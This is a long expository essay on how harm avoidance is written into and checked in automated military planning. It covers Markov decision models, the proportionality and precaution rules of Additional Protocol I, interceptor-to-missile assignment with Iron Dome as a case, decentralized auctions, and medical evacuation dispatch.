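# Specifying and checking harm avoidance in autonomous military planning

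## Planning under uncertainty and the legal duties toward civilians

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with software that chooses actions. A program of this kind, called a planner, takes a description of the situation and an objective, which is a quantity to maximize or minimize, and returns actions to take. Armed forces and emergency services use planners to move supplies, send out vehicles and decide which unit does which job (task allocation). Military interest in planners goes back decades. In *Planning Under Uncertainty in Safety-Critical Systems*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, Jamgochian (2024) mentions that large-scale logistics planning more than paid back thirty years of AI spending by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

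Early automated planners searched for a sequence of steps toward a goal, on the assumption that no facts were hidden and no actions would fail. Neither assumption holds in a war or a flood, where a plan that serves its objective may also kill bystanders. The planner's builders must decide how to count that harm, and they can express their decision mathematically in several ways. The law of armed conflict also has rules about such harm, but they were written with human commanders in mind.

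### Markov decision processes

The standard model for decisions with uncertain results is the Markov decision process. It has four main parts. A state s describes the situation and contains everything that matters for the next choice. An action a is something the planner may do. The transition model T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The reward R(s, a) is a number that scores the immediate result. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

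maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ], for t = 0, 1, 2, …

E is the average over all possible random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Take a rescue boat in a flooded town. The state holds the boat's position, its fuel and which streets are open. Heading down a street gets the boat through with probability 0.7 and leaves it stuck with probability 0.3, and the reward is the number of people it brings out. A policy covers the stuck boat as well as the lucky one, which a fixed list of steps would not. To find the best policy, the planner works with the value of each state, V(s), the most it can expect to collect from there on:

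V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ], summing over s′

Repeating this calculation across all the states brings the values steadily closer to the correct ones. This takes little computation for one boat and a small town, but ten boats with five possible jobs each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, nearly ten million, at every step. Planners for whole teams therefore split the problem into parts or approximate the solution.

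The discount factor affects how much weight a planner gives to future harm. Jamgochian's formulation discounts harm by the same γ as reward, so at γ = 0.95, a death twenty steps ahead counts about 36% as much as a death now. A designer who chose 0.95 because the sums converge well has also made a moral choice about future deaths, probably without realizing it.

### When the state is hidden

Often the planner cannot see the state. It gets observations, such as a radar return or a report by radio, which fit some states better than others. The partially observable Markov decision process adds these observations to the model, along with the probability of each one in each state. In place of a known state the planner carries a belief b, a probability for every state it might be in, and its policy gives an action for each belief. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

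b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a), summing over s

The planner calculates where the action probably led, gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, illustrate the model with a classic puzzle. One of two doors hides a treasure worth 10, the other a tiger that costs 100. Listening costs 1 and points to the tiger's true position 85% of the time. The planner starts at 50–50 and hears a noise on the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left becomes

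0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

Opening the right-hand door now has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so listening again, with a penalty of 1, is better. A second noise on the left raises the probability that the right-hand door is safe to 0.97 and the expected reward of opening it to about +6.7. The planner gathers evidence because the penalty for opening the wrong door is 100 times the penalty for listening, even though the objective has no separate term for caution.

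The result depends heavily on the 85% figure. Suppose rain lowers the true accuracy to 70%. After two noises on the left, the real probability is 0.84 and opening the door is worth −7.1, but the planner still computes +6.7 because it assumes 85%. Its arithmetic is correct, but the wrong accuracy figure leads it to open the door and lose on average.

Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. An exact policy must give the best course at every possible belief, and beliefs form a continuum. Exact algorithms therefore keep a list of candidate plans, each of which may be best over some range of beliefs. Looking one step further ahead can turn a list of n candidates into |A| × n^|Ω|, where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of possible observations. The tiger puzzle has three actions and two observations, so in the worst case the list grows from 3 candidates to 27, then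 2,187, then more than 14 million. Discarding candidates that are never best helps, but Lauri and colleagues still judge exact methods suitable only up to a few dozen states. For a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems in that class. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. Working planners therefore approximate, for instance by simulating many possible futures from the current belief and picking the action that does best in them.

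### Five ways to write harm into the objective

Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, and let H(π) be its expected total harm, which the planner computes the same way from a separate harm score.

A weighted penalty subtracts harm at a fixed exchange rate λ:

maximise J(π) − λ H(π)

Any ordinary planner can handle this because it leaves a single number to maximise. However, someone has to choose the weight λ, and Jamgochian points out that this may take expert knowledge of the trade-off. Some sensible compromises may also be unreachable whatever the value of λ.

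An average limit drops the exchange rate and caps expected harm at a budget c:

maximise J(π) subject to H(π) ≤ c

The cap applies to the average over everything that might happen, so a policy can run high risks in one place and pay for them with low risks elsewhere. A per-situation limit closes off that kind of trade. It caps the probability of harm at α in each kind of situation x separately:

maximise J(π) subject to P(harm | π, x) ≤ α for every x

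Suppose that under some policy, nine missions in ten take place in open country with a 1% chance of harm, and the tenth in a town with a 40% chance. The average is 4.9%, which satisfies an average limit of 5%. The policy fails a per-situation limit of 5% because of the town, but only if the designer has listed towns as a separate kind of situation. If "mission" is the only category, the policy satisfies the per-situation limit too.

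A hard rule works on the menu of actions and leaves the objective alone. If F(s) is the set of forbidden actions in state s, then

maximise J(π) with π(s) never in F(s)

A forbidden action stays forbidden however large its benefit. This is clear when the planner can observe the state. When the planner has only a probability estimate of the state, a rule against striking hospitals has to specify how probable it must be that a building is a hospital before striking it is forbidden. Forbidding strikes at any probability above zero would rule out almost all of them, since the estimate is almost never exactly zero, so the rule needs a numerical threshold.

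The last form is a strict priority order:

first minimise H(π); among the policies that tie, maximise J(π)

A planner that strictly puts reducing risk ahead of mission value would give up any amount of mission value for the smallest reduction in risk. Practical versions let the planner pursue mission value as long as risk stays close to the lowest achievable level.

### One choice, five formulations

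The choice of plan can depend heavily on the form of the harm-avoidance requirement. In a hypothetical example, plan A is worth 10 and has a 20% chance of causing harm, plan B is worth 8 and has a 4% chance, and waiting is worth 3 and harms nobody.

With a weighted penalty, A scores 10 − 0.2λ, B scores 8 − 0.04λ and waiting scores 3, where λ is the penalty weight. The planner picks A if λ is below 12.5, B if it is between 12.5 and 125, and waiting if it is higher. With a 5% limit on risk, the planner picks B. It picks waiting under a hard rule against any risk, and also under a strict order that puts harm first. If waiting itself carried a 1% risk, the hard rule would leave the planner with no permitted action, while the strict order would still lead it to wait, as the least harmful choice.

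Under the 5% limit, the planner picks B if it must commit to one plan. If it may choose at random and the limit applies to average harm, its best policy is to choose A with probability 1/16 and B otherwise. Expected harm is then exactly 5%, and expected worth rises from 8 to 8.125. Jamgochian explains that this happens in general because risky actions with large rewards use up whatever room the safe ones leave under the limit. A commander would probably struggle to defend the choice of A to the people it hurt. A per-situation limit permits the same randomization when there is only one kind of situation. To prevent it, the designer has to apply the limit to every action the planner might take.

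The forms also respond differently when a plan's worth changes. With λ at 20, the planner picks B. If the worth of plan A then rises from 10 to 20, A's penalised score becomes 16, against 7.2 for B, and the planner switches to A despite its 20% chance of harm. Under the 5% limit, the planner can't choose A except through the lottery, however much A is worth. Whether that is desirable depends on what the worth measures, and if it measures other people's lives, the limit may be the harsher rule.

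### Verification and validation

Verification shows that the system meets its written specification, for example that the program returns B when given these three plans and a 5% limit. Validation shows that the specification captures what people need from the system. Here, that means checking whether 5% is the right limit, whether "harm" should include injuries or a family made homeless, and whether waiting is really harmless. Usage varies, and Jamgochian applies "validation" to the search for sequences of decisions that end in failure.

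Verification is difficult because large problems force planners to approximate, so a plan may break a limit set in its specification. Jamgochian's first set of search methods can satisfy their limits if the search runs long enough, but they guarantee nothing if it stops early. A later method in the thesis stays within its limits whenever it stops, provided that the simpler controllers it chooses among stay within theirs. Even a complete proof depends on the model's probabilities being correct. The tiger planner with the wrong figure for its hearing would pass verification, and someone would have to compare the 85% with the sensor's record in the rain to find the error.

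### The duties in Additional Protocol I

The main treaty rules on attacks that endanger civilians are in the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (International Committee of the Red Cross), usually known as Additional Protocol I. The United States never joined the treaty, but it generally accepts these provisions as customary law, which binds states through their settled practice.

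Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction. The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits directing attacks at civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective.

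The proportionality rule applies to attacks on lawful targets near civilians. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires precautions in addition to distinction and proportionality. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. They must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and give warning where circumstances permit. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. An attack that satisfies proportionality can still be unlawful if the attacker failed to take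 a feasible precaution that would have saved people.

Of the rules compared here with the five formulas, distinction looks like a hard rule, since no military gain justifies attacking civilians as such. The rule for choosing between similar targets is a strict priority order, but it reverses the usual ranking by putting military advantage before harm. The planner first identifies targets that offer a similar advantage, with some leeway in what counts as "similar", and then chooses the one expected to cause the least harm. This is the only part of Article 57 that the United States does not regard as customary law. The duty to call off an attack assumes that somebody keeps updating the belief after making the plan. Proportionality fits none of the five well. It compares harm with advantage, as a weighted penalty does, but the treaty supplies no weight. A casualty threshold, a fixed number of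 expected civilian deaths above which commanders must refrain or ask a superior, is easy to program but leaves out the advantage. Whether software could compute proportionality at all has long been disputed.

### What "expected" and "excessive" leave open

The word "expected" has a precise meaning in probability theory but not in the treaty. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, trace the phrase "expected to cause" to the negotiations of the 1970s, where it replaced "create a risk of"; the conference's rapporteur could not explain the difference. Lawyers agree that speculative harm does not count and that certainty is not necessary, but they disagree about where the threshold lies between the two.

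Legal experts disagree about how to count uncertain civilian deaths, such as when an attack has a 10% chance of killing ten civilians. A minority of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, would multiply the two numbers and count one expected death, and Schmitt and Schauss agree with them. The majority of those experts refused to discount by probability. On their view, the attacker either reasonably expects the ten deaths and counts all of them, or regards them as mere speculation and counts none. A third group, which wrote a manual on air and missile warfare at Harvard, read "expected" as more likely than not, so it would count none of the deaths in this case. A planner that maximises expected value applies the minority view, even if its designers don't know about the dispute.

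Views are similarly split over how far ahead to look. The US Department of Defense leaves remote harms out of the comparison because they are hard to predict. Schmitt and Schauss would include indirect harm that an attacker could foresee, such as people freezing after an attack on a power grid in winter. For a planner, this choice determines which later states belong in the model.

"Excessive" is looser still. Schmitt and Schauss do not read it as "greater than". They adopt the Harvard group's phrase, a "significant imbalance" between harm and advantage, which a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances would have to recognise. They set the comparison out as a formula:

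Σ [value of each civilian or object × probability of harm] excessive relative to [value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it]

They add, more than once, that nobody should apply the rule mechanically, since the values on both sides are hard to measure. Delegates at the drafting conference had likewise complained that the rule requires comparing quantities that share no unit. The weight λ in a planner puts those quantities on a common scale, but the planner's designer has to make up its value.

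### Doubt about the target

All of this assumes that the attacker knows what the target is. The Protocol favors protection in cases of doubt. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, and Article 52 requires them to presume that homes, schools and places of worship are not in military use. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers these rules. Read literally, they would bar an attack whenever there was any doubt, but Schmitt and Schauss argue that states have never fought that way.

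Governments have filled the gap in different ways. The British manual applies the presumption of civilian status only when there is "substantial doubt", and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, attackers should be as certain of a person's status as the circumstances reasonably allow, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. The United States changed its position in July 2023. Its manual had denied that customary law presumes civilian status, but *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the press release on the revision, describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

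The new wording drew criticism at once. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), published in Articles of War by the West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, objects that the wording goes further than the treaty because the presumption no longer depends on doubt. Nasu and Watts ask whether soldiers will hesitate when they should not, and they call the presumption's status in customary law unsettled. In an autonomous system, the presumption would apply to the planner's starting belief and the evidence that could shift it, but neither version of the manual puts a number on either.

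Some scholars have proposed ways to vary the certainty required before a strike. The law professor Geoffrey Corn borrows graded standards of proof from American search-and-seizure law, lower for enemy soldiers and higher for people who appear to be civilians. Adil Haque, also a law professor, requires at least that the evidence that someone is a lawful target clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not. Above that minimum, Haque's standard rises steeply as the military value of the target falls, because killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss reject fixed tiers and weigh the value of a correct strike against the harm of a mistaken one, each multiplied by its probability.

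Their inequality shows what is at stake if someone does turn it into code. Let V be the value of hitting the right person, U the harm of hitting a civilian by mistake, and p the probability that the identification is correct. If the strike is equally likely to kill whoever is there, and a correct strike is sure to bring the desired effect, the condition reduces to

p > U / (V + U)

When V and U are equal, the identification must be more likely right than wrong. When V is four times U, a probability above 20% that it is right is enough, so an attack can pass with nearly an 80% chance that the target is a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss would presumably be appalled by this use of their framework, which they warn against applying mechanically. Haque's floor would block the attack however high V was, because it sets a minimum probability that the weighing cannot override. The case for such a floor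 seems strong for software, which applies its formula exactly as written.

### Recommending and engaging

A planner can be part of a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. In a decision-support system, it recommends actions, and a person approves or rejects each one. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The boundary between the two is less firm than these definitions suggest. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to bring AI into weapons.

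The same planner, with the same objective and λ, could serve in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and in a decision-support system that includes the person who approves it. How much that person can judge depends on what the software shows. If it presents plan B with a single score of 7.2, the officer sees neither the 4% chance of harm nor the weight of 20 that together reduced the score from 8. A hard rule may also have removed other options before the list appeared. An autonomous weapon has no such officer at the moment of attack, so the people who set its limits and activate it must make those judgments beforehand, for situations they can only partly foresee.

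## Assigning interceptors to incoming missiles

Weapon-target assignment is a kind of task allocation in which the units are weapons and the tasks are targets. In missile defense, the weapons are interceptors and the targets are missiles in flight. The planner's whole objective can then be to protect civilians, with no need for a separate limit on harm. But who gets protected still depends on how the planner's builders write that objective.

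The economist Alan Manne published the standard model in 1958, in *A Target-Assignment Problem*. Let Vⱼ be the value at risk from missile j, here the casualties to expect if nobody stops it. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that interceptor i destroys missile j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if interceptor i goes to missile j and 0 if it does not. The planner's task is to

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The product is the probability that every interceptor assigned to missile j fails. Multiplying it by Vⱼ gives the expected casualties from that missile, and the planner searches for the assignment with the smallest total across all missiles. Two interceptors that each succeed with probability 0.8 leave a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that the missile gets through. This calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently. If a bad radar track sends both to the wrong patch of sky, the second adds no protection.

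### Two interceptors and three missiles

Suppose a defender has two interceptors, each with an 80% chance of success, against three missiles. One missile is heading for a city, where it would cause 40 casualties on average, and another for a village, where it would cause 10. The third is heading for open desert but has a 10% chance of hitting a camp, where it would cause 60 casualties, so its expected casualties are 0.1 × 60 = 6.

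One interceptor would prevent 32 expected casualties at the city, 8 at the village or 4.8 at the camp, so the first goes to the city. This leaves 8 expected casualties there, of which a second interceptor would prevent only 6.4. The second therefore goes to the village, where it would prevent 8, and the camp gets none.

If the chance of hitting the camp rises to 20%, the desert missile's expected casualties rise to 12. An interceptor would prevent 9.6 of these, so the second interceptor goes to the desert missile instead of the one threatening the village.

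| Where the two interceptors go | Expected casualties, 10% risk to camp | Expected casualties, 20% risk to camp |
|---|---|---|
| Both to the city | 17.6 | 23.6 |
| City and village | **16.0** | 22.0 |
| City and camp | 19.2 | **20.4** |
| Village and camp | 43.2 | 44.4 |

The planner moves the interceptor from the village to the camp when the forecast probability for the desert missile reaches one in six. The villagers lose their protection because of a forecast about a different missile, even though nothing about the village has changed. The assignment also depends on the choice to multiply 0.1 by 60. If the planner instead followed the majority view in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, it would count the desert missile as either 60 or zero, and the camp would get an interceptor only if the count was 60.

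A planner that minimises a total may also leave a dangerous missile with a fair chance of getting through, in this case 20% for the one heading to the city. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, adds a ceiling εⱼ on that chance for each missile:

Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ ≤ εⱼ

This is a per-situation limit that treats each missile as a separate situation. A 5% ceiling for the city would require both interceptors and raise total expected casualties from 16 to 17.6. That might be justified if the city contained a nuclear plant and the figure of 40 did not capture the danger well. A 20% ceiling for each of the three missiles would require three interceptors, so a planner with only two would have no permitted plan.

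Norkin also considers maximising the probability of stopping every missile. With two interceptors and three missiles, that probability is zero for every assignment, so this objective gives good and bad plans the same score.

### Iron Dome

Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, makes a simpler version of this choice. According to its maker, Rafael, and the Israeli military, radar tracks each rocket, software predicts where it will land, and the battery fires an interceptor only if the rocket threatens a populated area or an important site. Neither has published how likely a hit on a populated area must be before the battery fires, or how the software ranks rockets when interceptors run short.

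The rule depends on a map of where people live. Tens of thousands of Bedouin citizens live in villages in the Negev desert that the Israeli state does not recognise, and during the 2014 war the authorities treated such villages as open ground. That July, a rocket killed a man in one of these villages, near Dimona. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel petitioned the High Court over the villages' lack of protection. Exposing the problem required validating the map against where people actually live, because software that ignores rockets heading for "open ground" meets its specification.

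The interceptors' success rate is disputed. The Israeli military put it at about 85% for the fighting of November 2012 and about 90% for 2014, counting only the rockets that the system tried to stop. In 2012 the system intercepted 421 of about 1,500 rockets, or 28%, but most of the rest were heading for open ground.

In *An Explanation of the Evidence of Weaknesses in the Iron Dome Defense System* (2014), the MIT physicist Theodore Postol argued that Iron Dome's true success rate was 5% or lower. He concluded from smoke trails in videos that most interceptors approached from the side or from behind, where they had little chance of destroying the warhead. Israeli missile-defense experts rejected his reading of the videos. The operations researcher Michael Armstrong instead used records of casualties and damage in *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel* (2018). He estimated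 that interceptors destroyed 59% to 75% of threatening rockets in 2014, but perhaps less than 32% in 2012. Armstrong's approach seems more informative because it measures what happened on the ground, though it depends on guessing what the rockets would have done without a defense.

The success rate, p, also affects where interceptors should go. In the example with two interceptors, the village gets one only if p is above 0.75. Below that, a second shot at the city's missile prevents more casualties because the missile is so likely to survive the first. If the planner assumes p is 0.8 but it is actually 0.3, the planner sends one interceptor to defend the city and one to defend the village. Expected casualties are then 41, compared with 35.6 if both interceptors had defended the city.

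Interception can itself cause harm, because debris from the rocket and the interceptor falls to the ground, and an interceptor that misses may land intact. In August 2024 an Israeli interceptor missed its target and came down near Nahariya, in northern Israel, injuring several civilians, according to the military's initial inquiry. Manne's formula does not include this harm. If each interceptor fired causes an expected d casualties from debris, firing the first one at a missile makes sense only when p × V is greater than d. For a rocket that will certainly land in an empty field, V is zero, so leaving it alone is right even if interceptors cost nothing.

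### Towns facing several missiles

Manne's formula gives each missile its own value, but a town under attack from several missiles is safe only if the defense stops all of them, or the ones that get through do no serious damage. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, therefore put the value on the places under attack, which in their model include population centers as well as military bases. If Wₖ is the value of place k, and πᵢ the probability that missile i destroys it after getting through, the planner's task is to

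maximise Σₖ Wₖ · Πᵢ [1 − πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^xᵢ], taking the product over the missiles heading for k

where xᵢ is now the number of interceptors assigned to missile i. This objective can lead the planner to abandon some places completely. Hosein and Athans, in *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, give a case with ten places of equal value, ten missiles heading for each, and 200 interceptors that succeed 60% of the time. Any missile that gets through destroys its target. The best plan assigns four interceptors to every missile heading for five of the places, and none to the rest. On average 3.9 places survive.

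An even split would give each missile two interceptors. Each missile would then fail to get through with probability 0.84, and each place, here a town, would survive all ten missiles aimed at it with probability 0.84¹⁰, about 17%. This plan saves 1.75 towns on average, less than half as many as the uneven plan, but it gives every town a chance of surviving. A per-situation limit requiring at least a 15% chance of survival for each town would force the even split and save about two fewer towns on average. Under the objective, there is no reason to choose one set of five towns over another. A government that used it would need some other way to decide, and would presumably find it hard to explain the result to the other five.

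Much of this conflict disappears if the defender can fire, see what happened and fire again. In the same case, the method of Hosein and Athans sends one interceptor at each of the 100 missiles and keeps 100 back. Around 40 missiles survive the first round, and the defender assigns the remaining interceptors only to those. All ten towns get some defense, and at least 7.1 survive on average. With half as many interceptors, each succeeding 80% of the time, at least 6.3 towns survive instead of 3.3, but three of the ten still get no defense in the first round. The gain also depends on accurate reports, because the planner will not send a second interceptor at a missile it wrongly records as destroyed.

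### Finding the best assignment

The rule in the example with two interceptors assigns each interceptor in turn to the missile where it prevents the most casualties. In 1959, denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling published an early algorithm for such problems in *On Optimum Target Assignments*. Hosein and Athans prove that the rule finds the best plan when all the interceptors are identical and each extra interceptor assigned to the same missile prevents no more casualties than the one before.

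The rule can fail badly when interceptors differ. Suppose one missile threatens 40 casualties at a city and another threatens 30 at a village. Interceptor X stops either missile with probability 0.8, while Y stops the city's with probability 0.75 and the village's with probability only 0.1. The rule sends X to the city, where it prevents 32 casualties on average. Y can then add at most 6, for a total of 38. Sending Y to the city and X to the village would prevent 54.

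Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Designers of real systems therefore accepted approximations. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for the Reagan administration's proposed missile shield, relies on rules of thumb, for example. Manne had already found a linear approximation that usually came close to the optimum.

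Some large cases can still be solved even though the problem is NP-complete. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent methods solve single-round problems with more than 10,000 weapons and targets. These methods treat each possible set of weapons for one target as a single option. There are far too many options to list, so the program starts with a few and adds only those that could improve the plan.

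Planning over several rounds is much harder. *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004) treats it as a Markov decision process whose state must record which missiles are still flying. N missiles give 2^N possibilities, or more than a billion for 30 missiles. Pytlak and colleagues avoid this by planning all the remaining rounds from the current situation, carrying out only the first, and then planning again with the new observations. Each plan ignores what later observations might reveal. An exact solution would also take those possibilities into account, but nobody has published one for problems of practical size.

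### Auctions without an auctioneer

All these methods need one computer that has all the information. If it fails or loses contact, the units have no plan. An auction spreads the computation across the units. Each unit calculates how much it could add by taking a task and bids that amount, and the highest bidder gets the task. An ordinary auction still needs an auctioneer, but *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes a method that doesn't. Each unit keeps a list of the highest bid it has received for every task and passes the list to its neighbors. A unit that finds a higher bid than its own gives up the task and looks for another.

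Their consensus-based bundle algorithm extends this to units that can take several tasks each. A unit builds an ordered list, called a bundle, by repeatedly adding the task that would raise its total score the most. If another unit outbids it on one task, it drops that task and any tasks it added later, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would do the earlier task.

Choi and colleagues prove that the units settle on an assignment in which no two have the same task. When the units also agree on the facts, the total score is at least half of the best possible. Both results require that adding other tasks first never makes a task worth more. The units also need a network that keeps passing their messages on.

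Protecting a town can break that condition. For example, two units with one interceptor each might face two missiles, either of which would destroy the town. Together the units would save the town 64% of the time, but stopping only one missile saves nothing. An auction based on what each unit adds by itself would therefore give neither a reason to bid and leave the town undefended.

The bundle algorithm also assigns each task to at most one unit, whereas a dangerous missile may warrant interceptors from several. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, remove that restriction. In each round, every unit lists the changes to its own weapons' assignments that would improve the overall plan, along with the size of each improvement. The units exchange these lists and merge them into one, sorted from largest improvement to smallest. They accept the first change,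 delete every other change that involves the same weapon or the same targets, and continue down the list. Because the objective is a sum with one term for each target, changes that affect different targets cannot interfere with each other. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the total improvement to the plan is exactly the sum of the improvements listed for the accepted changes.

Mammadov and colleagues tested the method in simulations with random values and success probabilities, using up to 30 targets and 15 units. Across 100 such problems, it usually needed one round of messages to match what two older methods reached in three to six. On problems small enough to check every assignment, it came very close to the best one within two rounds. One of the older methods, the single-task auction of Choi and colleagues, cannot assign two weapons to one target. Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge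 that this put it at a disadvantage.

The simulations counted rounds of messages, which gives little evidence of what happens when messages fail to arrive. Each unit must wait until it has the lists from all the others, but the design also assumes that units need not know how many others there are. A unit without that number can't tell when it has every list. The method also needs synchronised rounds, although Mammadov and colleagues criticise a rival method for needing them.

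### Dividing one limit on harm

Two units that want to intercept the same missile can easily settle the dispute by comparing bids. A limit on the whole fleet's harm is harder to apply, because any two actions can conflict if together they exceed it, even when their targets are different and far apart. Suppose ten units share a limit of one expected civilian casualty, and one unit is considering an action that would add 0.3. Whether it may go ahead depends on what the other nine have done or are about to do.

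The fleet can keep to a shared harm limit while all its units stay in contact. Using the merged list of Mammadov and colleagues, each unit could keep a running total of harm as it works down the list and skip any change that would exceed the limit. All ten units would reach the same answer. But suppose the network splits in two after the fleet has used 0.6 of its limit. If a unit on each side sees 0.4 remaining and takes an action that uses 0.3, each will appear to have obeyed the limit, but the fleet's total will be 1.2 times the limit.

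Dividing the limit in advance, with 0.1 for each unit, keeps the planned total from exceeding one even if units lose contact. However, no unit can then take the action with a harm of 0.3, even if that action is very valuable and the other units have little need for their shares. Units could lend each other unused shares, but only while they can communicate. The rest of the fleet cannot reclaim the share of a unit that has lost contact, because that unit may already have used it. If three units lose contact, the remaining seven have to treat 0.3 of the limit as used.

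Two extensions of the bundle algorithm address parts of this problem. Whitten, Choi and colleagues, in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, cover tasks whose value depends on whether another task is assigned, or on when that other task happens. A pessimistic unit bids on such a task only once the condition is met, while an optimistic one may bid before then. For a limit on harm, only pessimistic bidding is safe, but a pessimistic unit that has lost contact may do nothing at all. Ponda, Huber and colleagues (2011), in *Avoid communication outages in decentralized planning*, make plans that keep the units connected, which helps with outages the planner can foresee.

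The bundle algorithm avoids assigning the same task to two units even when they have conflicting information, but it does not keep their total harm within a limit. In missile defense, a mistake in assigning tasks usually wastes an interceptor, while a mistake in applying a harm limit can kill people. Even if the limit is divided perfectly among the units, staying within it depends on correct estimates. Ten units with the same faulty population map could all exceed their shares at once without detecting it. Harm can also add up over many separate attacks, even if each stays within its own limit.

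### The same formula in attack

The formula works equally well for choosing what to attack if Vⱼ stands for a target's military value instead of the casualties a missile would cause. But the objective included civilians only through those casualties, so after the change nothing in it represents the people near the target.

If a target is worth 40 and each weapon destroys it with probability 0.8, the first weapon adds 32 to the expected military gain, the second 6.4 and the third 1.28. If each weapon also causes 2 expected civilian casualties, the gain per expected casualty falls from 16 to 3.2 and then to 0.64. A planner using the standard formula would still send the third weapon if it had no better use for it.

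Some models, such as the single-round model that Pytlak and colleagues present, require every weapon to be assigned to a target. Norkin allows weapons to remain unused, as do Mammadov and colleagues. Norkin also limits the chance of missing a target. In defense, this limit guarantees protection to the people under a missile, but in attack it can force the planner to add weapons, and so cause more harm, until the target is almost certain to be destroyed.

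The formula also assumes that everything on the list is a proper target. This is reasonable for a rocket heading for a city, though even air defenses sometimes misidentify targets. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The assumption is much weaker on the ground, where a vehicle may belong to a family, and a high pᵢⱼ makes a mistaken attack more deadly.

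Mammadov and colleagues write that advanced assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage", but their objective includes only the value of surviving targets and the cost of weapons. Harm would be easy to add as a weighted penalty. With a weight of 1 per casualty, the planner in the example stops after two weapons, because the third would gain 1.28 but lose 2. With a weight of 4, it stops after one. The penalty can be calculated separately for each target, so the proof that improvements add up would still hold, and units could bid as before.

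## Dispatching medical evacuation and choosing which harm to count

Medical evacuation planners assign helicopters to wounded people much as missile-defense planners assign interceptors to missiles. The aim is again to save lives, and most of the harm a plan can do comes from making people wait. The measured harm depends on what the designers count. A patient who reaches the hospital after 65 minutes counts as a failure under one objective and a success under another, and a death may count differently if the patient would have died anyway.

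### Which helicopter to send

The US military usually sends the nearest available helicopter. *A Markov Decision Process Model for the Optimal Dispatch of Military Medical Evacuation Assets* (Keneally, 2014) compares that practice with the best policy for a Markov decision process. The state records whether each helicopter is idle and, if it is busy, which zone it is serving. Four helicopters and four zones give at most 5⁴ = 625 states. Each time a request comes in, the policy chooses which idle helicopter to send. It must send one if any is idle in the patient's zone or a neighboring one. Otherwise the patient travels by some other means, such as a truck.

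The reward depends on how badly hurt the patient is. Urgent patients need evacuation within two hours, priority patients within four and routine patients within 24. Keneally gives 10 points for an urgent patient and 1 for a priority patient, but only if the patient reaches a hospital within 60 minutes of the request. Routine patients earn no points. The planner maximises the long-run average reward without discounting, so next month's patients count as much as today's.

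Keneally applied the model to southern Afghanistan, with one helicopter in each of four provinces. When all four are idle, the best policy sends the nearest helicopter to every urgent or priority patient. For a routine patient in Helmand, where 58.5% of requests arise, it sends the helicopter from neighboring Nimroz, where 0.4% arise. The patient waits about 43 minutes on average instead of 39, but Helmand's helicopter stays free for a more urgent patient.

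This policy depends on an accurate forecast of where the next call will come from. Keneally had no access to the restricted evacuation records, so he estimated each province's share of requests from the number of troops killed there. If calls for wounded civilians follow a different pattern, the planner will hold helicopters back in the wrong places.

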